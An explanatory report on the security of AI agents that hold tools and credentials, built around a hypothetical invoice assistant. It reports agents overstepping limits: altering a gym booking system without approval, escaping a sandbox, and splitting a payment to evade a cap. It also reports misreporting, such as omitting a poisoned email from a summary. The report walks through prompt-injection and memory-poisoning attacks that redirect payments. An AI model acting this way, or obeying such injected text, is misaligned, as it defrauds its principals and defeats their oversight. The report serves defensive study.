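# Security of AI agents with tool access and network credentials: compromise, recovery and human control

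## What an agent with tools and credentials is, and how it can go wrong

An AI agent is a system in which a language model (a program that generates text) chooses actions towards a goal that a person has set, and ordinary software carries them out. An agent can open a mailbox, edit a file or prepare a payment, then use the result to choose its next action, repeating this until the model judges the task done, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. To act on real systems, an agent needs credentials, such as access tokens. These are secrets that prove to a service that the sender of a request has permission to make it.

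The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, sets no such limit in its June brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The brief treats the main danger as consequential action outside the scope the agent's deployers intended, and it traces such action to faulty instructions, hostile inputs and errors that compound over many steps. It divides responsibility among developers, deployers, tool providers and users, and notes that the potential damage grows with the permissions a user has granted.

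### The agent loop

Suppose a small firm runs an agent as its invoice assistant. The assistant reads a shared mailbox, edits a folder of accounts, sends replies to suppliers and prepares bank payments. One morning the bookkeeper types a request to process the new invoices. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes what happens next in the case of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the invoice assistant would work in the same way:

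1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles the context: all the text the model will receive at this step. The context contains the firm's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the bookkeeper's request.
2. The model processes the context and generates output. The output is either a final message or a tool call, a structured request such as "read message 212 in the shared mailbox".
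3. The harness executes the tool call. It attaches the mail token, sends the request to the mail service and receives the message.
4. The harness appends the result, here the full text of a supplier's email, to the context.
5. The harness sends the longer context to the model, and the loop repeats from step 2 until the model outputs a message with no tool call in it.

An agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times before it returns control to the user. Each new context begins with all of the previous one, so an email that entered at the third step is still there at the fortieth. The harness compacts the text only when it grows too long, replacing the conversation so far with a shorter version.

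Codex labels messages with roles that rank the developer's instructions above the user's. The model still receives everything, including the bookkeeper's request and a stranger's email, as one sequence of tokens, the small units into which software splits text.

### Which part is the model and which is ordinary software

"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models. To make a bank payment, the model only writes a few lines of text that name a tool and fill in its arguments. Other software extracts the arguments and performs the operation. The model receives a description of the tool and the result of the call, but never the code behind it. It doesn't need the bank token either. A harness can keep the token out of the context, so that the model can't repeat it even if an email contains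 instructions to do so.

Code runs between the model's proposal of an action and the action's effect, so a programmer can put a security rule there. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) defines the harness partly by this position. The harness mediates between model output and external action, keeps state between calls to the model, constrains which actions are possible, and handles memory and recovery outside the model. Liu divides an agent system into eight layers. One sets the conditions for carrying out a proposed action. Others determine the scope of credentials, when the loop must stop, how a person can interrupt it, and which records are kept.

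The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes probabilistic controls from deterministic ones. Probabilistic controls, such as training a model to disregard suspicious instructions or using a classifier to flag them, make a bad action less likely but still possible. Deterministic controls, such as withholding a permission or blocking a network connection, hold no matter how persuasive the text in the agent's context is. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes the same distinction between what an agent tends to do and what it is able to do.

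People use the word "harness" for both instructions to the model and checks in code, which makes the two easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines the harness as the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates, such as a rule never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. If that rule is a sentence in the context, the model will usually follow it, but other text in the context may outweigh it. An email can't switch the rule off if it is a check in the code that submits expenses. A firm that buys an invoice assistant needs to know whether such rules are written in the context or enforced in code.

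The firm also needs to know whether the check covers every tool. Some tools, such as web search and code execution in Anthropic's service, run on the model provider's servers, and the firm's own software is usually notified of what ran only after it has finished. Bolin explains that Codex applies its sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what code can reach) only to the command-line tool it supplies. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

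### The invoice assistant and its permissions

Anthropic already sells small businesses a package that connects Claude to QuickBooks, PayPal, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365, so that it can chase invoices, plan payroll and close the month's books. The Decoder reports that the user signs off before the software sends, posts or pays anything. Smith's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* describes a pilot in which agents start and complete business payments with no human authentication. Both uses are hard to reconcile with the agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks.

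The invoice assistant has a relatively cautious setup. It holds a separate token for each of its three services, and the bank queues every payment the assistant prepares until the bookkeeper releases it.

| Service | What the assistant reads | What it can change | Who can write to this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | All messages and attachments in the shared mailbox | Sends mail in the firm's name to any address | Anyone who knows the address |
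| File store | Invoices, the ledger, and a supplier list with bank details | Creates, edits and deletes files in the accounts folder | Staff, the assistant itself, and suppliers whose attachments it saves there |
| Bank | Balances and transactions, including their reference lines | Creates payments, which wait for release | Staff, and anyone who sends the firm money, through the reference line |

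The last column is longer than the firm's owner might expect. A stranger can get text to the model by sending an email, or by transferring a penny with a message in the reference line. Text from outside can also end up in the accounts folder, where it looks like the firm's own material.

Some combinations of permissions are more dangerous than others. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email agent that receives a message with hidden instructions and forwards private correspondence to the attacker. The attack works only because the agent can read mail from unknown senders, access sensitive messages and send mail out. The invoice assistant has all three permissions and can also prepare payments.

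### Three routes to harm

**An attacker's text directs the agent.** A stranger emails a firm an invoice as a PDF. In small print, the stranger has written that a regular supplier has changed banks, and that any system processing the document should update the supplier list and pay the new account. The model treats the small print as an instruction and outputs the tool calls. This is prompt injection, and it succeeds because nothing in the context firmly separates instructions from material to process. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse". The attacker needs no password and no access to the firm's network. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists as a separate type of adversary someone who controls only content that a system may later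 retrieve, such as web pages, PDFs and emails. It adds that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The damage the PDF can do therefore depends on what the firm has allowed its assistant to do.

**Somebody misuses or steals the agent's access.** A junior employee with no access to the bank asks the assistant to prepare a "refund" to a private account, and the assistant does so with its own token. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a larger, hypothetical case in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool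 in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. More simply, a thief can copy the bank token from a badly protected file and send requests to the bank directly, even when the model isn't running.

**An agent can depart from its task without an attacker.** In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The agency classes this as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the literal objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention. Better models may not solve this problem. Anthropic reports that its more capable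 models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, and that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

The invoice assistant could similarly get around a payment limit. If it has been told to clear all overdue invoices and the firm's software rejects a £9,000 payment for exceeding a £5,000 limit, it might prepare two payments of £4,500. Anthropic gives an example of better behaviour, in which an agent filing travel expenses finds that a hotel charge exceeds the nightly cap and pauses to ask whether it should look up the company's policy before trying again.

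Anthropic sorts risks by origin, into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. Xu and colleagues separate flaws inside the agent from outside attacks and from failures that arise as agents interact with tools and with each other. Sorting by route instead helps the firm because each route needs a different repair. After an injection, the firm has to find the hostile text and every copy the assistant has saved. If a token is stolen, the firm has to revoke it. A confused deputy needs narrower permissions or a check on who is asking, and an agent that games its instructions needs a different task or firmer limits. One incident can involve more than one route, as when injected text leads an agent to send its own token to the attacker.

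### Why the logs may not tell them apart

At 10:14 the bank records a new payment of £4,500, requested with the assistant's valid token, to an account the firm has never paid before. The stranger's PDF, the junior employee, a thief or an assistant trying to clear a backlog could have caused it, and the bank's log would be the same in every case. Anthropic describes the same problem with injection, where a poisoned tool result steers an agent into sending data out and the log shows only "a successful, authorized API call". The Australian Signals Directorate warns that records made under a trusted agent's identity look legitimate and delay detection. Anomaly-detection software is little help where it has learned to classify the agent's activity as normal.

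The harness can keep a better record. Liu recommends storing the full trajectory of a run, meaning the ordered sequence of model responses, tool calls and results. By comparing the trajectory with the bank's log, an investigator may be able to work out what led to a payment. A thief's payment has no matching tool call in the harness. An injected payment follows soon after a document that contains the instruction, and the junior employee's request is in the mailbox. In the backlog case, the trajectory shows a rejected payment followed by two smaller ones, and no outside text that explains them.

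That comparison takes work, and the evidence can be poor. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agent logs are often huge and repetitive, and that identical prompts can lead to different actions, so a successful rerun shows little about the original run. Bolin describes how Codex compacts a conversation by replacing older parts with a list that includes an encrypted item. The firm then cannot read what the model was working from unless the harness has saved the original text elsewhere.

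### Where a person can act

A person can intervene before an agent acts, while it is running or afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends controls at each stage: mandatory approval for decision steps, live monitoring with the ability to interrupt, and auditing and reversal after the task ends. At each stage, the bookkeeper needs enough information to recognise the problem, enough time to act and a working way to intervene.

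A person reviewing an action before it happens needs time, information and a means of acting. Time is the easiest to supply, since the payment waits in the bank's queue. Information is harder, because a screen that shows only a familiar supplier's name and a plausible sum gives the bookkeeper no reason to refuse. The bookkeeper would have a reason if the screen also showed that the bank account was changed that morning based on an emailed PDF. The hold on the payment is the means of acting, and it has to be in software that the model cannot bypass. The Frontier Model Forum supports confirmation for high-stakes or irreversible actions but warns that prompts which users passively click through may create an illusion of oversight.

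During a run, the assistant may read an email, change the supplier list and send a reply in less time than the bookkeeper takes to open the monitoring page. The bookkeeper needs a live view of the tool calls and a stop control that the harness enforces. Stopping the harness does not cancel a request that a service has already accepted, or stop a thief from using a copied token on another machine. To block the thief, the firm has to revoke the token at the bank.

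Afterwards, the bookkeeper needs a complete list of the changes, before the money is moved again or colleagues rely on the altered accounts. How much the firm can repair depends on arrangements it made earlier and on other people's systems. If the file store keeps old versions, the firm can restore yesterday's supplier list. It can cancel a payment still in the queue, but recovering one already released may depend on the receiving bank's cooperation. If a reply disclosed another supplier's prices, the firm can only ask the recipient to delete it.

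## Prompt injection: how text an agent reads comes to direct its actions

Prompt injection has a direct and an indirect form. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types a message meant to override the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker never interacts with the agent and instead leaves the text in material the agent will fetch later, such as an email or a web page. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls the indirect form agent hijacking. The indirect form matters most for the invoice assistant because it reads email from strangers.

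### One email, step by step

Suppose an attacker has broken into a real supplier's mailbox and sends an ordinary invoice from it. Below the total is a paragraph about new bank details, worded as a step in processing the invoice. The bookkeeper makes the usual request, and the loop runs like this:

1. The model outputs a tool call to open the message. The harness confirms that the assistant may read the mailbox and adds the message to the context.
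2. The model receives the firm's standing instructions, the bookkeeper's request and the attacker's paragraph as one text, and generates a next step that fits all of it. The paragraph looks like part of processing invoices, so the model may output a call that edits the supplier list.
3. The harness executes the edit, because the file token permits changes in the accounts folder.
4. The model looks up the supplier, finds the new account number in the firm's own list and outputs a call to create a payment.
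5. The bank queues the payment for release, and the model ends its run with a short report that the new invoices are ready.

No check failed. The assistant used only permissions the firm had given it, and by the fourth step the attacker's account number came from a file the firm trusts. The closing report may also omit the change. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public contest that tested whether attackers can hijack an agent without the user noticing.

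Criminals have defrauded human clerks with similar emails for years. But a clerk may phone the supplier to check. A trick that fools one clerk may also fail on the next, whereas firms that run the same model with similar instructions share its weaknesses.

### Why the model has no enforced boundary

The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022 after SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website pastes a visitor's input directly into an SQL command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into the name field can change the command, perhaps making it return every customer's record.

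Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by using parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with blanks in it, and sends the values for the blanks separately. The database works out the command's structure before it fills in the blanks, so it treats each value as data, whatever characters the value contains.

A language model has no such stage. The harness's labels for requests and tool results are tokens like any others, and the model respects them only because training made that likely. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the agent's next action as a random draw from the model's output:

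a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

Here *f* is the model, *p* the user's prompt, *Tr* the trajectory of earlier actions and their results, and *M* the agent's stored memory. The model conditions on all three inputs, so an attacker who controls a single tool result controls part of *Tr* and can shift the probability of every action that follows.

The comparison would fail even if somebody built a model with separate inputs for instructions and data. A customer's name should never change what a database does, but a supplier's email should change what the invoice assistant does, since it determines whom to pay, how much and by when. If outside text could not influence the model's actions, the model would be useless for processing invoices. The firm wants the assistant to act on some parts of the email and disregard the rest, and which parts it should act on depends on the task.

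Siu and colleagues object to an earlier definition under which any prompt inside a document or tool result counts as an attack, because users often want an agent to follow such prompts. They say an indirect injection occurs when the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's objective. A direct injection occurs when an authorised user's prompt conflicts with higher-ranking instructions. They give the example of a command to delete a particular file, which is routine when it comes from a user tidying a folder but destructive when a stranger has planted it. Because the command is worded the same way in both cases, a filter that checks only the wording can't block the attack without also blocking the cleanup.

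To tell the two apart, software would have to determine which input led to an action, where that input came from and whether the action advances the user's aim. Siu and colleagues call the components that would do this "oracle functions", an idealisation that may have no perfect implementation. The harness can record where each text came from, but it is much harder to establish which text caused a given tool call, because the text is processed inside a neural network.

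### Where the text gets in

In 2023 Greshake and colleagues showed that prompt injection worked on products already in use, including Bing's chatbot, by planting instructions in content the system would retrieve. Entry points have increased as agents have gained more tools. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses.

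A coding agent reads comments and documentation that strangers contributed to a repository. A browsing agent may read parts of a page that human visitors don't see, such as metadata and comments in the page's code. The invoice assistant receives the reference line on a bank transfer as a tool result.

Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. If the firm connects a currency converter from an outside supplier, the supplier's description of it enters the context on every run, even when the assistant never uses the converter. The supplier could change the description after the firm has reviewed it, unless the harness locks the version. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, injected text can enter those notes and return in a later run.

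### What the public competitions found

In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues published AgentDojo, a repeatable test of prompt injection set in simulated workplaces, including a bank and an office mail system. The agent has an ordinary task, and an attacker tries to make it carry out a different one. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* describes a test of this type, in which the simulated data contain placeholders wherever untrusted text would realistically appear, such as the body of an email or a line item on a bill. When the agent fetches an item with a placeholder, the test replaces the placeholder with an attack, which stays in the simulated environment for later tool calls. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

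Fixed tests like this go out of date once developers have trained against the attacks in them. Public competitions avoid this by paying people to invent new attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to violate specific policies. They succeeded more than 62,000 times. Averaged over the contest, the success rate was 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect attacks. Dividing all successes by all attempts gives only about 3.4%, so these averages must have been calculated differently. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, such as making an unauthorised payment, where the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones.

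A second contest covered only indirect injection and set the harder goal that Dziemian describes, in which the agent also had to hide the attack from its user. The organisers worked with British and American government institutes and with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios covering tool calling, coding and computer use. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

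The second contest used newer models, but it also used different scenarios and required attackers to conceal the attack, which made success harder. The results therefore don't show that agents became much safer between the two contests.

Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, ran both contests and has held 19 in all since September 2024. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for the latest, held from 16 to 27 November 2026. Of 24 models, attacks succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3% of attempts) and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). These figures do not separate prompt injection from other attacks.

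### Why a low rate per try can mislead

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the contest, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark. The benchmark rate was higher partly because the contest counted every attempt, including clumsy ones, while the benchmark used attacks that Gray Swan rated as very strong. Repetition raised the success rate further, to 33.6% for an attacker with ten tries and 63% for one with 100.

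Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p* and no try affects another. A single try fails with probability 1−*p*, and *k* tries all fail with probability (1−*p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and about a 63% chance within 100. An attacker can make 100 attempts at almost no cost by emailing an invoice assistant that opens every message in a public mailbox.

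The formula assumes independence, and the results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how far from true that can be:

| Tries | Chance of a success if tries were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured rate falls behind because the scenarios are not equally hard. If a model never fell for an attack in half of them and fell for 9.4% of attempts in the other half, the average for one try would still be 4.7%. But after 100 tries, the attacker would have succeeded in nearly all of the second half and none of the first, or about 50% overall. Results for Claude Opus 4.6 have a similar pattern. VentureBeat reports, from that model's system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model), that none of 200 attempts worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded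 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%.

Attempts can also depend on one another in a way that helps the attacker. A person who sees why one attempt failed will write a better one, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. In the 2025 contest, a selected set of the strongest attacks reached a nearly 100% success rate against most models within ten queries.

Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that between 15% and 50% of attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. Attacks should carry over more easily between two firms that use the same model. An attacker can test attacks on a copy of the assistant, built on the same public model, and then send a working email to 1,000 firms, so no single firm would see repeated attempts.

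### How the newest models score

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of prompt injection. The first used attacks from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to invent them. Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 99.99% of the direct attacks. The second test used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

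Astra did better on both tests, but the improvement was much larger on OpenAI's own attacks, where the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On Gray Swan's attacks it fell by a factor of three, or three and a half after converting to a rate per try with the formula above. A likely reason is that OpenAI also trained Astra against automated attacks like those GPT-Red produces, which prepared it better for the first test than for attacks that people devised. TechRepublic adds that OpenAI's percentages describe its test environments, not the probability of a breach in actual use.

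A cheaper model from the same developer can be considerably weaker against indirect injection. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol matches Astra on direct attacks but fails on 2.87% of indirect ones, nearly 14 times Astra's rate.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised Anthropic's system card, gives the success rate of adaptive attacks in coding as 0.41% for the new generation and 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario.

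Google's newest models have since done better on Gray Swan's public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon rank first, with Anthropic's models close behind. Models whose weights anyone can download are generally more vulnerable. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, among the most vulnerable, along with Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

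| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 1 | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 1 | 2.87% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan attacks from early 2026 | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.5% | iAfrica |
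| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Gray Swan has since moved to a second version of its injection benchmark, so Astra and the Gemini models may have faced different attacks. Developers' own tests differ even more. VentureBeat compared four developers and found that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 with Gray Swan's attacks, an adaptive attack tool and 129 browser environments, while OpenAI used an internal test of connected services for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since retired that test because recent models score too well on it.

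Results also depend heavily on who writes the scenarios. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, adds attacks to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Across 21 models, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases. The most resistant models ranked in a similar order to Gray Swan's, with attack success rates of 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2. Models did far worse on another vendor's test, *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026), in which each of eight leading models failed most of the 147 workplace scenarios.

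Published numbers may be biased, because companies that sell protection benefit from alarming results and developers benefit from reassuring ones. Gray Swan has mixed incentives. Gray Swan (2026) states that it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control, but it also tests models privately for the laboratories it ranks. Its ranking of models is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage. Across these tests, even the best models sometimes fail, and the choice of model can change the risk more than tenfold.

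### Defences inside and around the model

Developers reduce these rates in several ways. One is to train the model on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a tool result. The training includes many conflicts between these ranks and rewards the model for following the higher one. This has worked very well for direct injection. On OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones.

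Part of that gap probably comes from a difference between the attacks. A direct attack usually has to contradict a rule the developer wrote. Neither the firm nor the bookkeeper gave an instruction about changed accounts, so the supplier's paragraph about new bank details only has to look like a detail of the task. A ranking of instructions may not help here, because it only settles conflicts and the model may not find one.

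The harness can also mark untrusted text. It might put each email between delimiters, or insert an unusual character between the words, and tell the model to treat anything marked this way as material to process, never as instructions. An attacker who can guess the delimiter may forge the end of the marked passage, which a random delimiter prevents. But marking the email doesn't remove its persuasive content, and the model still has to read it to find the amount due. Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that attackers now write long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, according to iAfrica.

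A classifier is a separate model that inspects incoming text, or the agent's proposed actions, and blocks whatever looks like an attack. It faces the difficulty that Siu and colleagues describe, because a real notice of changed bank details and a fraudulent one can be identical word for word. A strict classifier will therefore block genuine emails from the firm's suppliers. With added safeguards, the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface after 200 attempts fell from 78.6% to 57.1%, so the attacker was still more likely than not to succeed.

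### What happened when attackers adapted

Developers of such defences often reported attack success rates close to zero, but they had usually tested only against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew which defence they faced and could adapt to it. An automated attacker tries a text, scores the defended model's response and revises the text, repeatedly. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

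The paper also reports a contest for human attackers, with ten models and five defences. Each contestant received a pair of tasks from AgentDojo, one for the user and one for the attacker, and had to write an injection that led the agent to complete both. This was a stricter standard than the one for the automated attacks, which only had to achieve the attacker's goal. It is also closer to a real fraud, in which the bookkeeper gets the invoices processed and has no reason to look further. The organisers paid $200 for the shortest working injection on each challenge, which rewarded attacks short enough to fit in an ordinary message.

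Defenders reasonably respond that laboratory conditions favor the attacker, who gets feedback after every attempt and can make a great many of them. A stranger who emails the invoice assistant may get no reply and can't tell whether the model ignored the text, a classifier blocked it or the bookkeeper refused the payment. This argument is weaker where the attacker can rehearse on the same public model, though private checks in the firm's harness that the attacker can't copy strengthen it.

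How well attacks transfer between models therefore matters, and the evidence is mixed. He and Zharmagambetov published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but on none of the closed models. They released these as a set of attacks that did not transfer, so we can't tell from them how often attacks transfer.

OpenAI has responded by making the defender adapt as well. It trained GPT-Red through self-play, rewarding it for finding successful injections, then used automated attacks of this kind to train its main models. The fall from 27.0% to 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks is good evidence that this training helps against attacks from outside OpenAI. It doesn't fully answer *The Attacker Moves Second*, because Gray Swan collected those 1,810 attacks in the first half of 2026, before Astra's release in September, so none were written to target Astra. Zou makes the same criticism of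 fixed benchmarks in general and argues that they create a false sense of security.

Lang (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* that OpenAI now compares injection to social engineering, in which people manipulate employees by pretending to be someone else, rather than to a fault that an input filter can remove. Firms don't expect training to make every clerk immune to fraud, so they also limit what one deceived clerk can do. Agents likewise need designs that stay secure even when the model is fooled. A firm should still choose a resistant model and turn on its classifiers, since they stop most attempts with little effort, but neither is a guarantee.

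### Attacks found in the wild

In April 2026 the security company Forcepoint published ten injection payloads (pieces of attack text) that it had found on live web pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several. One used a supposed ban from the copyright owner to try to stop AI systems from answering questions about the page. Another was an instruction to credit a named consultant with the content and recommend that the user hire him.

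Other injections were meant to do serious damage. One was written to make coding agents delete files and folders, and another to obtain a secret API key while hiding the request. A third contained a payment link, a fixed sum of $5,000 and complete steps for an agent with access to a payment account. Mayur Sewani, the Forcepoint researcher who described them, concluded from these details that the writer of the third intended it for immediate use rather than just as a test.

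These findings show that people are planting attacks, but not that any agent obeyed one. Infosecurity Magazine identifies no victims and reports no financial losses. Several of the payloads used stock phrases about ignoring earlier instructions, which are among the easiest for current models to resist and for filters to catch.

EchoLeak shows that a widely used product can be vulnerable, but it too is not a case of proven harm. This flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, allowed an indirect injection to take data out of an organisation without the user clicking on anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it in 2025, with no known attack on a customer. Cross also cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. If the estimate is sound, it implies that some organisations have suffered losses, but an average does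 not show how many.

The lack of confirmed victims is weak evidence that attacks rarely succeed. Forcepoint could find the payloads because they were on public pages, but the traces of a successful hijack are in the victim's private logs, where they look like authorised activity. The victim may also record the loss as an ordinary payment error.

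## How a compromise persists and spreads between sessions and agents

When the bookkeeper closes a session, the harness discards the context, including the attacker's email. Anything the assistant wrote while following the email remains. The supplier list still contains the attacker's account number, and the next morning a new session with a clean context will use that list to prepare a payment without opening the email. Instructions can survive the same way. If the assistant also saved a note that this supplier's bank changes need no confirmation, the note could affect how it handles every later change.

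*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of persistence. Retrieval-dependent text stays in a document or mailbox and takes effect again only if a search or tool call returns it to the context, which may never happen. Retrieval-independent text is in a memory that the harness loads into every session, so it is active whatever the task.

### Where hostile text survives

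An agent's long-term memory stores facts and preferences from one session to the next. In some products the model decides what to save, and in others separate software extracts entries after each session. The harness later adds these entries to a new context, where they look like things the user once said. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes a case similar to that of the invoice assistant. A user asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to summarise four unread emails. One of them, disguised as a note from the owner, contained a "memory" to save. The agent, running GPT-5.4, saved it to the user's permanent profile and left that email out of its summary, so the user saw nothing unusual.

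When the harness compacts a long conversation into a summary, the model reads that summary at every later step, even if the user resumes the session days later. The summary can make a stranger's claim look like an established fact, and it can drop limits the user set. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which summaries kept on average only 17% of users' constraints. Summaries can also cause harm without an attacker. Willison (2026) highlights OpenAI's report that some of its models wrote prompt injections into their own summaries during training.

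Coding agents load configuration and project files, such as CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session and treat them as the owner's guidance. Hostile text can get into these files through a tampered software package or a configuration copied from the internet. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) planted files that presented removing security checks as good engineering. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages to the user. Even agents that flagged the file as an attack sometimes wrote vulnerable code.

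Shared folders carry text between assistants, so a colleague's assistant may open a stranger's PDF from the accounts folder and treat it as a company record. Clearing an assistant's memory does not remove a hostile tool description, because the harness reloads the description from its settings or the tool supplier's server.

A message from one agent to another enters the recipient's context and perhaps its memory. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when a compromise starts with another organisation's agent, the receiving firm cannot see or control the path it took. Agents can also open channels that nobody planned, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents built in July 2026.

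### Experiments on memory

In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stored preference can override an agent's rules about tools. They took 36 tools from each of two popular frameworks for building agents, made a safe and a risky version of each tool, and set the agent to prefer the safe one. Through ordinary conversation, they got the agent to store a preference for the risky version. They then cleared the conversation and assigned a harmless task.

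GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the risky tool in 97–100% of tasks. Memories meant to change the order of steps, for instance by moving an audit from before a transfer to after it, worked in 53–69%. Neither failure occurred with harmless memories or none. After being corrected in conversation, the agent still returned to the risky tool whenever a later task retrieved the memory. A bookkeeper who tells the assistant to stop may therefore wrongly believe the problem is fixed.

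These attackers could talk to the agent directly, which a stranger sending invoices can't do. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested a more limited attacker, who could only add text to a single tool result in the first session. The agent, running GPT-5.6 Luna, then worked through a series of tasks in banking, travel, office work or team chat, using one of five memory systems. The researchers tried both plain attack text and text that another model had tuned for each memory system.

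| Memory system | Plain text: runs with a later attack | Tuned text: success in the first session | Tuned text: runs with a later attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 19% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 4% | 30% |
| Letta | 17% | 26% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 10% | 40% |
| Memora | 39% | 25% | 67% |

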